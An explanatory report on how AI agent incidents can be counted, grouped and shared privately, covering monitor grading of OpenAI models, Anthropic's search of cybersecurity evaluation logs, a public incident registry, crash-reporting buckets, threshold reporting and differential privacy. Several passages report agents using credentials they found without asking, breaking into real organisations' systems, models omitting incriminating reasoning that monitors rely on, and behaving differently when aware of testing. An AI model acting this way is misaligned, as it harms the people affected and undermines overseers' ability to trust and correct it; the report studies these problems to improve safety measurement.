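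Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking, much as the bank's agent used the database password. The monitor gave grade 3 to 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). It gave neither model a grade 4.

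The rate depends heavily on which grades are counted. Another 13.62% of Astra's endings received grade 1 or 2, for faults such as overstating its success, which is more than 200 times the share at grade 3. The total also does not show differences between types of fault. Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, the behaviour that started the bank's incident.

Both models had the same tasks, so the choice of denominator can't explain the difference between them. Detector error might explain some of it. If the monitor wrongly gave grade 3 to 0.05% of harmless endings, about 27 flags for each model would be false. That would leave 7 real flags for Astra and 46 for Sol, making the improvement more than sixfold instead of twofold.

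Missed cases could have the opposite effect and exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. To explain the whole improvement, the share of cases caught would have to fall from, say, 90% for Sol to 42% for Astra. That seems unlikely for grade 3 behaviour, since OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are visible without the reasoning. A smaller fall could still explain part of the improvement. Sol may also have been an easy model to improve on, as OpenAI had earlier found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended.

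The replays were also not quite realistic. When a judge model compared Astra's endings with the originals, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. Excluding cases where either model showed this awareness made little difference to the gap between them. OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from its customers' and treats the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company. It now runs similar monitoring on all tool use by Astra outside the company, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), so it could calculate the same shares for customers' work.

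### Searching old logs

A company that keeps full records can search them again when it learns of a new kind of failure. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. An evaluation run is a single test session in a controlled environment that logs the model's actions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access. In each, a faulty setup gave it access, and it broke into a real organisation's systems.

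Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. But the incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company, and counting runs instead of incidents gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Counting affected computers would give another figure, since in one incident Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

None of these figures measures how often deployed agents go wrong. The models had been told to break into something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products. The runs were also not independent, because the four attacks on one company all came from one test whose fictional target had the same name as a real website. A rate for how Claude behaves when a supposedly sealed test is open to the internet would have to use the number of runs with that fault as its denominator.

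The search is more informative about how incidents go unnoticed. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before Anthropic looked. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity, so neither would have appeared in a count based on victims' reports. The search found all three incidents within a day of starting.

Anthropic could search this way because the tests were its own and it had kept the transcripts. For customers with zero data retention, a vendor would have no old prompts or responses to search. A search of one company's records also doesn't cover what its models do elsewhere. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case as separate from the three.

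### Why public cases don't give a rate

Outsiders without access to company logs can still collect public cases. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, news and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels. The team works for a company that sells security products for agents and acknowledges this as a conflict of interest.

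| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. This is not the probability that a failing agent causes harm, because the share depends on how many harmless demonstrations researchers publish. Another 200 would lower it to 27%.

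The same problem can make autonomy look more dangerous than the data can show. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records came from researchers demonstrating flaws, while more than half of the autonomous ones came from attacks or failures in actual use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, harm occurred in 42% of records for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. They don't consider the adjusted figures reliable either, because some combinations of autonomy level and source contained only one or two records.

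Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, so the registry's counts have no denominator. Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using them to estimate how common failures are, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works. Vendors that disclose more look worse, and safeguards that succeed seldom make the news. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records. The registry counts an attack once, whether it hits one victim or thousands.

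Dividing 487 by an estimate of all agent use wouldn't solve this, because the share of incidents that become public is also unknown and probably changes from year to year. An outage like PocketOS's gets noticed, but the bank's incident would probably never become public.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It lists 92 failures that involved no attacker, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agent security, involve instructions planted by an attacker, so a developer who relied on it would never test for what happened at the bank.

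The registry has the same gaps as other public databases. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487. Deployers could often fill in both from their own logs.

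## Can agent failures be grouped and counted as software crashes are?

A vendor that receives thousands of records like the bank's needs to know how many describe the same fault. Software companies have handled the same problem with crashes since the late 1990s by having each computer send a short label first, and asking for more data only when they need it. Vendors could group agent failures in a similar way, but less reliably, because an agent's failure has no equivalent of the line of code where a program crashed.

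### How Windows Error Reporting works

Microsoft has run its crash reporting system, Windows Error Reporting, since 1999. By 2009 it covered about a billion computers (Glerum, Kinshumann et al., *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, 2009). When a program crashes, the computer builds a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the failing instruction within that component. Microsoft puts reports with the same label into one "bucket". Ideally, a bucket would hold every report of one bug and no reports of any other.

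If the user agrees to send a report, the computer contacts Microsoft in up to four stages:

1. It sends the label and checks whether Microsoft wants more data for that bucket.
2. If so, it fetches a list of what to collect.
3. It uploads the data, usually a "minidump", which is a small extract from the computer's memory.
4. It confirms that it has finished and fetches a link to a fix, if one exists.

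More than 90% of reports end at stage 1 because Microsoft already has enough data about the bucket. By default, the system tries to collect only three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. Programmers can ask for more when a bug is hard to explain, and one team collected 100,000 dumps for a single bucket.

Companies can also have their computers send reports to a private server, then choose which ones to pass on to Microsoft. A bank could do the same with its agents' reports.

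Microsoft sent the labels unencrypted because they contained no customer data. But a label reveals which version of a program is failing on a computer, which could help an attacker. Dark Reading's *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders* mentions news that the US National Security Agency had used the error reporting system to get feedback on its attempts to break into computers.

### How well the buckets match the bugs

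In a sample of 300 million reports, the labels produced 25 million buckets, an average of 12 reports each, but the reports were spread very unevenly. When Microsoft tested Office 2010 on 9,000 of its own staff, a quarter of each program's reports fell into fewer than 0.3% of its buckets, while another quarter were spread over about 90% of them. Programmers could therefore fix a large share of crashes by starting with the biggest buckets.

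The most common mistake was to split one bug across several buckets. Glerum and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the share of reports affected by counting reports that were alone in a bucket, along with those in a second bucket that programmers had traced to a known bug. The total ranged from 17.7% of reports for Outlook to 36.8% for PowerPoint. It is an upper limit because some of the lone reports may have been one-off events.

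Microsoft seems to have merged different bugs into one bucket less often than it split one bug across several. As it improved its rules, it moved less than 4% of any month's kernel crashes (crashes in the core of Windows) to new buckets. Either mistake would distort a count of agent incidents, because splitting makes a fault look rarer than it is and merging can hide a new fault in an old one's bucket.

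Large numbers of reports can also reveal a cause that no single report shows. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes that appeared to come from its own code, but 96% of the affected computers were running the same device driver from another company, far more than the driver's market share would explain. The driver's maker then found the bug. An AI vendor could look for similar patterns in the tools that agents use if deployers reported which tools they had installed.

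### Consent and public counts at Mozilla

Mozilla collects separate data for counting crashes of its Firefox browser and for diagnosing them. *Crash pings* describes a small "ping" that Firefox sends automatically unless the user has opted out, and a full crash report that it sends only with permission. The full report can contain private information from memory. Mozilla doesn't need every full report, and accepts only 10% of those from the standard desktop version.

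The pings give Mozilla a better estimate of how often Firefox crashes, because full reports come only from people who agree to send them. Glerum and colleagues at Microsoft believed that users submitted 40% to 50% of error reports on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on its successor, Vista. Someone comparing raw totals could have concluded that Vista was worse software just because more users agreed to send reports.

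When the pings show that a crash is common but Mozilla has too few full reports to explain it, Firefox can ask affected users for the reports stored on their computers, according to Mozilla's *Unsent crash reports in Firefox*. In *Crash report on demand documentation on SUMO*, a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer expected to prompt about 5,000 users at a time once the feature reached the standard version. A vendor could likewise ask a few deployers for traces once a fault had appeared often enough to justify the request.

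People need to know what they are agreeing to, though. One user complained on Mozilla's bug tracker that the consent window let users choose whether to include the current page's address, but gave no warning that the report could contain sensitive parts of memory. A developer at the bank might likewise send an agent's trace without realising that it contained a working password.

Mozilla publishes lists of the most common crashes in each release, according to its *Crash reporting* page. Mozilla's *Glossary* says that every field in a crash report is treated as protected until a review marks it as public. Outsiders can therefore see which crashes are common without seeing what was in the memory of anyone's computer.

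### Fingerprints in code scanners

Programs that scan code for security flaws have a related problem, because a scanner that runs every night should recognise yesterday's flaw even after someone has added ten lines above it. Many scanners write their results in SARIF, a common format that the standards body OASIS defines in *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata01* (2023). Its partialFingerprints field holds codes that help match one result with another.

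GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* gives 39fa2ee980eb94b0:1 as an example of such a code. Scanners typically produce these codes with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string, always the same one for the same text. According to a developer replying to jamacku (2023) on GitHub, one tool joins the file's name, the identifier of the scanner's rule and the text of the affected line with spaces removed, then hashes the result.

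Fingerprint matching works within one codebase, but even there it is fragile. GitHub warns that it closes the old alert and opens a new one for the same flaw if the file's path changes between scans. A contributor to the OASIS mailing list argued that matching takes more than comparing two fingerprints, and that partial fingerprints are a fallback for when an exact match fails. Matching flaws across two companies would be even harder, because their files have different names and contents. A fingerprint for agent failures would have to leave out such details and use features both companies share.

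### A fingerprint for the bank's incident

The bank could reduce its trace to the classes of tool the agent used, the permission it had and the outcome. Suppose the classes are "run" for executing code, "read", "connect" for logging in to a system, and "write". The agent ran the test, searched the code and read the old configuration file, logged in to the live database, read the customer records and wrote them into the test. After merging consecutive steps of the same class, the bank would get this line:

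`tools=run,read,connect,read,write;permission=credential-not-issued;outcome=task-completed`

The bank would put the line through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one character of the line gives a completely different fingerprint, so every company would have to use the same words, order and punctuation.

Suppose two other companies have incidents. An insurer's agent also found a password and decided to use it, but reran the test before logging in. A retailer's agent took the same steps as the bank's, but did so because an attacker had planted instructions in a file. A good fingerprint would match the bank's incident with the insurer's but not with the retailer's.

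| Features used | Insurer (same cause) | Retailer (different cause) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and outcome | Match | Match, wrongly |
| Those two plus the order of tool classes | No match, wrongly | Match, wrongly |
| All of these plus exact tool names and model version | No match, wrongly | Probably no match, but only because the software differs |

The coarse fingerprint merges two faults that need different fixes. The finest one probably differs for each company, so nobody would learn that the fault had spread. Mozilla's *Signature Generation* describes the same trade-off for crashes, where signatures that are too coarse group unrelated crashes and ones that are too fine produce groups so small that nobody is likely to look at them.

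Long runs make the problem worse. If two 20-step runs have the same cause, and each step has a 90% chance of belonging to the same class in both, the full sequences would match only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The bank could instead list each tool class once, in alphabetical order, which would restore the match with the insurer. To exclude the retailer, it could add a field for the source of the instruction to log in, but someone would have to work out the source from the trace.

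Including the outcome in the fingerprint is also questionable. PocketOS's agent, like the bank's, found a credential and used it without asking, but it deleted a database. If the fingerprint included the outcome, the two incidents wouldn't match, even though the same fix might have prevented both.

### Why agents are harder to group than programs

When a program crashes, it leaves a call stack, a list of the functions that were running and which called which. Mozilla builds its crash signatures by going down this list, skipping functions that reveal little about the cause and joining the names of the informative ones. Microsoft found the position of the failing instruction even more useful than the program's name. That position accounted for 68% of the buckets in the sample of 300 million reports.

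An agent failure has no equivalent of the position in the code where a program crashes. The surrounding software may have a call stack, but the decision to use a password comes from the same model, running the same calculations, as the decision to ask for permission. The steps an agent takes can also vary between failures with the same cause, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

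Agent failures often produce no error either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently because of a bad decision many steps earlier. At the bank, the login is easy to identify as the harmful step, but the mistake that led to it may have come earlier.

Finding the step that caused a failure is still a research problem. To create training examples, *AgenTracer* (2025) replayed failed runs with changes and introduced faults into other runs. The model trained on these examples outperformed much larger models by up to 18.18% at identifying the agent or step responsible for a failure. But it needs the full trace, whereas a Windows computer can calculate a crash's label from a few facts about the crash.

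The closest existing method to the bank's fingerprint is probably the one in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026). When traces contain no error signals, it groups them by the outcome and the path the agent took through its modules. It uses these groups to choose a varied sample of failures for improving an agent, so a few wrong groupings do little harm. The same mistakes would change a published count of incidents.

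### Grouping by meaning

A language model could read each trace and group failures by cause instead of by their steps. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model infers the likely cause of a failure and compares it with descriptions of the groups so far. It then assigns the failure to an existing group, improves a description if necessary, or creates a new group.

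Anyone grouping agent failures still has to choose how broad the groups should be. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found four broad patterns in 900 traces, including acting before checking the facts and replacing missing items with plausible alternatives. These patterns occur across model families, but they are too general for a vendor to use in deciding what to fix. At the other extreme, *ProbeAgent* (2026) produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, or one for every 2.3 failures on average.

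Different methods can also sort the same failures differently. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and a set of keyword rules each tagged the same set of experts' written explanations of failures. On average, the two methods agreed on only about a third of the tags that either one chose. The keyword rules may have been the weaker method, so this doesn't show that the model was wrong. But if two companies used different classifiers, their counts would be hard to combine.

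A category from a fixed list reveals little, as long as the model that assigns it runs at the bank. Letting the model create its own categories is riskier, because a name such as "copied customers from the mortgage database" might disclose private details.

Another option is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Unlike hashes, embeddings can reveal near matches. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) used them to compare 142 failures from a run of 500 tasks and found that 115 were similar to at least one later failure. All the tasks came from one benchmark, so some failures may have been similar because their tasks were, rather than because they had the same cause.

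Embeddings probably leak more than the other options. The vendor could write possible descriptions of the bank's incident, compute their embeddings and see which came closest to the incident's embedding. The vendor could then keep improving its guesses, because it would see how close each one was, whereas a wrong guess about a hash gives no clue to the right answer.

### Why a plain hash is not anonymous

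Anyone who knows the format of the bank's line of text can hash every possible line and look for one that matches the bank's hash, even though nobody can reverse SHA-256 to recover the line directly.

With four tool classes and consecutive repeats merged, there are 484 possible sequences of length one to five (4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324). If there are also four permission values and five outcomes, there are 484 × 4 × 5 = 9,680 possible lines, which an ordinary laptop could hash in less than a second.

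The bank might as well send such a coarse line as plain text. Hashing seems more useful when the line includes sensitive details, such as the name of an internal tool, but a vendor may be able to guess those too. If it suspected the bank of using a particular product, it could hash lines containing that product's name and compare the results with the bank's hash.

*STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) suggests slowing attackers down with hash functions that are deliberately slow to compute. This helps only if there are many possible inputs to guess. At one second per guess, testing all 9,680 lines would still take less than three hours. The bank could instead add a secret random string before hashing, but if every company added its own, identical faults at different companies would no longer have the same fingerprint.

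A keyed hash solves this by mixing the same secret key into every deployer's fingerprint, so an outsider without the key can't test guesses. However, if thousands of deployers hold the key, one will probably leak it, and if the vendor holds it, the vendor can test guesses itself. It is safer to give the key to a separate organisation, whose server helps each deployer compute its fingerprint without seeing the text or revealing the key.

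### Revealing a fault only when enough companies share it

STAR, which Davidson and colleagues developed at the browser company Brave, combines this kind of key server with threshold reporting. The recipient can read a value only after a minimum number of reporters have sent it. For the bank, with a threshold of ten companies, it would work like this:

1. The bank's software uses the key server to turn its line of text into a long random-looking number. Any company with the same line gets the same number.
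2. The software splits the number into three parts. It uses one to make an encryption key, another to prepare a "share" of that key's secret, and the last as a tag.
3. It encrypts the line, along with any extra data such as the model version, and sends the vendor the encrypted text, the share and the tag.
4. The vendor groups reports by tag. Once it has ten shares with the same tag, it can reconstruct the encryption key and read all ten reports.

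With a threshold of three, the software hides the secret in a formula such as y = 7 + 2x + x², where the secret is 7, the value of y when x is zero. Companies with the same fault have the same formula, and each sends one random point on the curve as its share, such as (1, 10), (2, 15) or (3, 22). Only one curve of this type passes through all three points, so three shares are enough to recover the secret, but infinitely many pass through any two. The real system uses much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which fewer points than the threshold reveal nothing about the secret.

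The method is fast enough for routine use. Davidson and colleagues used it to process a million reports in about 20 seconds. The method also gives exact counts, whereas differential privacy adds noise to the results.

STAR is less suitable for short, predictable fingerprints, because the vendor could pose as a deployer and ask the key server for the tags of all 9,680 possible lines. STAR limits this by having deployers obtain their numbers in one period and send their reports in the next, after the key server has replaced its key. The vendor would therefore have to guess before any reports arrived, and the key server could restrict the number of requests. Davidson and colleagues still warn that the values must remain somewhat unpredictable. The key server must also be independent of the vendor, since the two could otherwise test guesses together.

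The vendor can see how many reports share a tag even when it can't read them. It can also see who sent them, unless they pass through a relay that removes the sender's address. Filing nine false reports to expose a real one would work here too. Davidson and colleagues don't try to prevent such attacks, but the key server could make them harder by checking that each deployer is a real business.

Each company would have to count as one reporter, however many agents it ran. Otherwise, ten developers at the bank could reach the threshold by themselves and reveal a fault that no other company had.

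Besides hiding rare faults, a threshold makes grouping mistakes more serious. Suppose 12 companies have the same fault, but small differences in their traces split them into three fingerprints of four companies each. None would reach a threshold of ten, so the vendor would never learn about the fault. Microsoft and Mozilla can correct such mistakes by improving their rules and running them again on stored crash data. A vendor that held only encrypted fingerprints would have to send the new rules to deployers and ask them to recalculate the fingerprints from traces they had kept.

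If the reports were anonymous, the vendor wouldn't know which companies to ask for more data about a common fault. It could instead publish a list of the fingerprints it wanted to investigate, along with any known fixes. The bank's software could download the list and check it locally, and the bank could then decide whether to send part of the trace.

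## What does differential privacy protect, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's data can change a published result. Exact counts have no such limit. Suppose a vendor announces that ten of its million agents had an incident today, and a competitor knows what happened to every agent except one used by a bank. If the competitor knows of nine incidents, it can conclude that the tenth was at the bank. Nobody knows that much in practice, but a competitor can get closer by filing false reports. Adding random noise to the total blocks this kind of subtraction but makes the total less accurate.

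### The definition and the privacy budget

Imagine running the same calculation twice, once with the bank's agent reporting an incident and once with it reporting none. The calculation is differentially private if every possible result is almost as likely in one case as in the other. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, give the condition as:

P(A(v₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(v₂) ∈ R)

Here A is the noisy calculation, v₁ and v₂ are any two values the contributor might have, and R is any set of possible results. When a central party runs the calculation on everyone's data, the same inequality applies, but v₁ and v₂ are replaced by any two full datasets that differ in one contributor.

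Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, what the bank's agent did has no effect on the probability of any result, so the result carries no information about it. At ε = 1, a change in what the agent did can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A competitor that thought there was a 1% chance of an incident at the bank could raise its estimate to at most about 2.7% after seeing the result, whatever else it knew.

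Differential privacy doesn't protect against inferences from how agents behave in general. If published totals showed that half of all coding agents at banks used stray passwords, a competitor would suspect a particular bank's agent even if that bank had never sent a report.

### Randomised response

Randomised response is a survey method from the 1960s for questions that people may not want to answer honestly. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of asking someone whether they belong to the Communist Party. The person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" based on the second flip. Each answer is true 75% of the time, so a "yes" is three times as likely from a member as from a non-member, and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

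The software around an agent could report the answer to "did this agent have an incident today?" in a similar way. It would report the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. Setting p / (1 − p) equal to e^ε gives p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.731 when ε = 1.

If T of n agents had an incident, the vendor should expect this many "yes" answers:

E(Y) = pT + (1 − p)(n − T)

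After receiving Y of them, it can solve for T to get an estimate:

T̂ = (Y − (1 − p)n) / (2p − 1)

Suppose there are a million agents and ten true incidents. With no incidents, the vendor would expect about 268,941 "yes" answers, all of them false. The ten incidents raise this by less than five, while chance alone moves the number of "yes" answers by about √(np(1 − p)), or 443, in either direction. Dividing by 2p − 1 gives the estimate a standard error of about 960. The vendor might estimate 800 incidents, or minus 1,100, so the count is useless.

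Adding agents would help only slowly, because the number of incidents grows in proportion to the number of agents while the standard error grows with the square root of that number. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the vendor would need about 37 billion agents before the expected count reached twice its standard error.

### Adding the noise centrally

Alternatively, every agent can send its true answer to a central party, which adds noise once, to the total. This is usually Laplace noise, a random number x whose probability falls exponentially with its distance from zero, in proportion to e^(−ε|x|). One agent can change the true count by at most 1, and shifting the probability curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

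The noise has a standard deviation of √2 / ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1. If the true count were 10, the vendor would publish a number between 7 and 13 about 95% of the time.

| ε | Highest that a 1% suspicion could rise | Standard error with noise on each device | Standard deviation of central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10,000 | 14 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 960 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 36% | 138 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 7 | 0.14 |

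A larger privacy budget wouldn't make the on-device method accurate enough to be useful. Even at ε = 10, which offers hardly any protection, the standard error is 7 on a true count of 10.

Adding noise centrally gives far more accurate results because the central party sees every true answer. The bank would have to trust that party with its true answer and hope that no hacker or court order exposed the data before it was deleted. If each device adds the noise instead, which is called local differential privacy, the bank has to trust only the software on its own machines.

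### Protecting a firm instead of an agent

The calculation so far protects one agent's answer. But the bank may run thousands of agents, and it probably wants to hide whether it has a problem at all. If ε = 1 for each agent, a bank with 5,000 agents could have a total ε of 5,000, which gives it no protection.

To protect a firm's whole record, the central party has to add enough noise to hide the largest change that one firm could make to the total. If each firm may contribute up to 5,000 incident reports, the noise has to be 5,000 times as large as it would be for a single report, so its standard deviation rises from 1.4 to about 7,070.

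If the central party counts at most five reports from each firm, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 7, but the total becomes biased. Suppose 990 firms have two incidents each and ten firms have 500 each. The true total is 6,980, while the capped total is 2,030. Averaging many weeks of results would cancel out much of the noise but none of this bias. The cap also hides the firms with the worst problems. If one of the ten went from 500 incidents to 5,000, the capped total wouldn't change.

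A cap of 500 would remove the bias in the original example, with noise of about 707, or 10% of the true total. But the central party can't simply set the cap at the largest firm's count, because the cap would then reveal something about that firm.

Sometimes it works better to count the firms that had at least one incident this week. One firm can change this count by only 1, so the central party could protect each firm's whole record for the week with noise of 1.4, but it would learn nothing about how many incidents each firm had.

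Two systems with the same ε can therefore offer very different protection. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on judging claims about differential privacy.

### How daily reports use up the budget

Noise protects a contributor less when they report repeatedly. If a device adds fresh noise to each of T reports, the limit on the ratio rises from e^ε to e^(Tε), as Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin explain in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017). A year of daily reports at ε = 1 could use a total privacy budget of 365.

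A vendor could instead divide a budget of 1 across the year. If it adds noise centrally and one agent can change each day's count by 1, the noise in each daily total would have a standard deviation of about 516. The standard deviation would be about 74 for weekly totals and 1.4 for a single count of the agents that had an incident during the year. Publishing less often is probably the easiest way to improve accuracy, but a regulator might have to wait months to learn of a new fault.

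Repeated reports are especially revealing when noise is added on the device and the true answer stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues consider someone who answers the same question 100 times, using fresh coin flips to randomize each answer. If 75 of the answers are "yes", the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1 in 10^24.

Their remedy is memoisation, in which the device chooses a noisy answer once, then stores and reuses it. But Ding and colleagues acknowledge that memoisation violates strict differential privacy, because the recipient can tell when a contributor's answer changes. This would be a serious weakness for incident reports, because an agent's true answer would be "no" on most days, and a sudden change after months of identical reports would reveal the incident. Flipping some of the stored answers at random makes the change harder to spot, but adds noise.

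### Google, Apple and Microsoft

Google used RAPPOR in its Chrome browser to learn which home pages malicious software was setting without users' consent. About 14 million people who had agreed to send statistics took part each day. Chrome converted each home page's address into a string of bits and randomised the bits in two stages, one permanent and one new for each report. The privacy budget was 0.53 for a single report. The limit for any number of reports on an unchanged home page was about 2, by Erlingsson and colleagues' formula.

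Using RAPPOR, Google could identify a home page only if more than about 14,000 of the 14 million people had it. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses were common enough to identify, though these accounted for about 85% of the reports. In another test on 10,133 Windows computers, RAPPOR detected the malicious program BADAPPLE.COM, which made up an estimated 2.6% of the reported programs. It would have missed a program on only a few of those computers.

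Apple announced its own system in 2016 but didn't disclose the privacy budgets. Korolova, who had worked on RAPPOR, joined a team that reverse-engineered Apple's software to find them. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) reports a budget of 1 or 2 for each item, but the settings allowed a total of 16 a day across four uses, such as emoji and new words. One use didn't yet seem to work on Macs, so the practical limit was 6 a day there and 14 on iPhones. The budget was renewed every day, and any unused part carried over.

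Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using differential privacy at all, but objected that users couldn't make an informed choice without knowing the total privacy loss. Apple could also raise the privacy budget without telling anyone, and an early version of iOS 11 allowed at least 29 more units of loss a day.

Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an overview that covers iOS 11, gives privacy budgets. For keyboard suggestions, a device could send two contributions a day at ε = 4 each, for a daily total of ε = 8, which allows a probability ratio of about 3,000. Apple says it can't easily combine one person's reports because it stores them without identifiers or IP addresses and deletes them within 18 months. These measures may protect users well in practice, but they depend on how Apple handles the data and aren't part of the mathematical limit.

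According to the digital rights group Access Now, Google gave each value of each metric its own privacy budget, while Apple gave a single budget to each category of related metrics.

Microsoft used local noise in Windows 10 to measure how many seconds people spent in each app. Every six hours, each computer sent one random bit per app, which was more likely to be 1 the longer the person had used the app. Ding and colleagues report a privacy budget of 0.686 for one app in one round, or 1.672 for any number of apps together, since a person has only six hours to divide among them. Microsoft used memoisation to limit the privacy loss over longer periods.

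Ding and colleagues studied 3 million users over 31 days to see how well memoisation would hide them. For each app, more than 2 million users produced the same simple pattern, which made them hard to tell apart. But between 1% and 5% had a pattern shared with at most one other person. Their reports would reveal that their behaviour was complex and irregular, though not what they had done. A firm whose agents had just started to fail might stand out in the same way.

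Apple still adds noise on the device. For Genmoji, its tool for generating custom emoji, Apple randomly polls devices about fragments of prompts and sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

Google has moved towards adding noise later in the process. In 2024, its keyboard app Gboard combined noise on each phone with anonymous aggregation, which hides each report among many others. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) calculates ε = 0.315 for the released results, with an allowance of 1 in 10 billion for exceptions to the limit. By March 2025, Google had replaced the on-device noise with a system called confidential federated analytics, according to InfoQ (2025).

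Phones using the newer system send encrypted data to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading what is inside. Published software there computes the counts and adds the noise. Google also uses the system to measure what people record with its Recorder app, with ε = 1 for each user's whole contribution. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, acknowledge that the guarantee is subject to known weaknesses in the hardware. An AI vendor could use the same design to get the accuracy of central noise if deployers trusted the processor.

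### Adding up reports that nobody can read

Secure aggregation offers similar accuracy without special hardware. It uses cryptography to reveal a total without revealing the individual reports. *Prio* (2017), a scheme by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh, does this by splitting each report between servers run by different organisations.

Suppose the bank and the retailer each had an incident today and the insurer did not. The companies use arithmetic that wraps around at 101, as a clock wraps around at 12. The bank's software picks a random number, 37, and sends it to server A. It sends 65 to server B so that the two numbers add up to 1, because 37 + 65 = 102 and 102 wraps around to 1.

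| Firm | True value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Insurer | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Retailer | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| Total, wrapped at 101 | 2 | 28 | 75 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. Adding the two totals gives 28 + 75 = 103, which wraps around to 2, the number of incidents. Neither server can learn the bank's answer on its own, because every share looks like a random number. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a much larger number, which has to exceed the highest possible total.

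This alone wouldn't stop the retailer from splitting the number 50 instead of 1, so Prio also requires a proof that each report is well formed. A value x is 0 or 1 exactly when x(x − 1) = 0. The retailer's software does this multiplication, encodes the working as polynomials and sends each server a share of them. The servers then jointly check the polynomials at a random point. An invalid value would almost certainly fail, and the check reveals nothing about a valid value except that it is valid. A similar proof could show that a firm's count was no higher than a cap of five, but not that the count was true, so a firm could still deliberately report zero.

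Secure aggregation does not replace differential privacy, because the published total is still exact and a competitor could use false reports to expose the bank's real report. To prevent this, each server could add Laplace noise to its own total before publishing it. No organisation would then see the bank's report, and for the million agents at ε = 1, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 2, compared with 1.4 if a single central party added the noise.

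### From Prio to an internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is standardizing this approach as a protocol. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-server system that keeps individual reports private as long as at least one server follows the rules. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), specifies the underlying cryptography, including how servers detect invalid reports.

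The protocol reached its twentieth draft on 21 October 2026 and is not yet a published standard. The working group has reached consensus, but the draft still needs a write-up and a revision to deal with issues from the group's final review. The group had planned to submit it for approval in December 2023.

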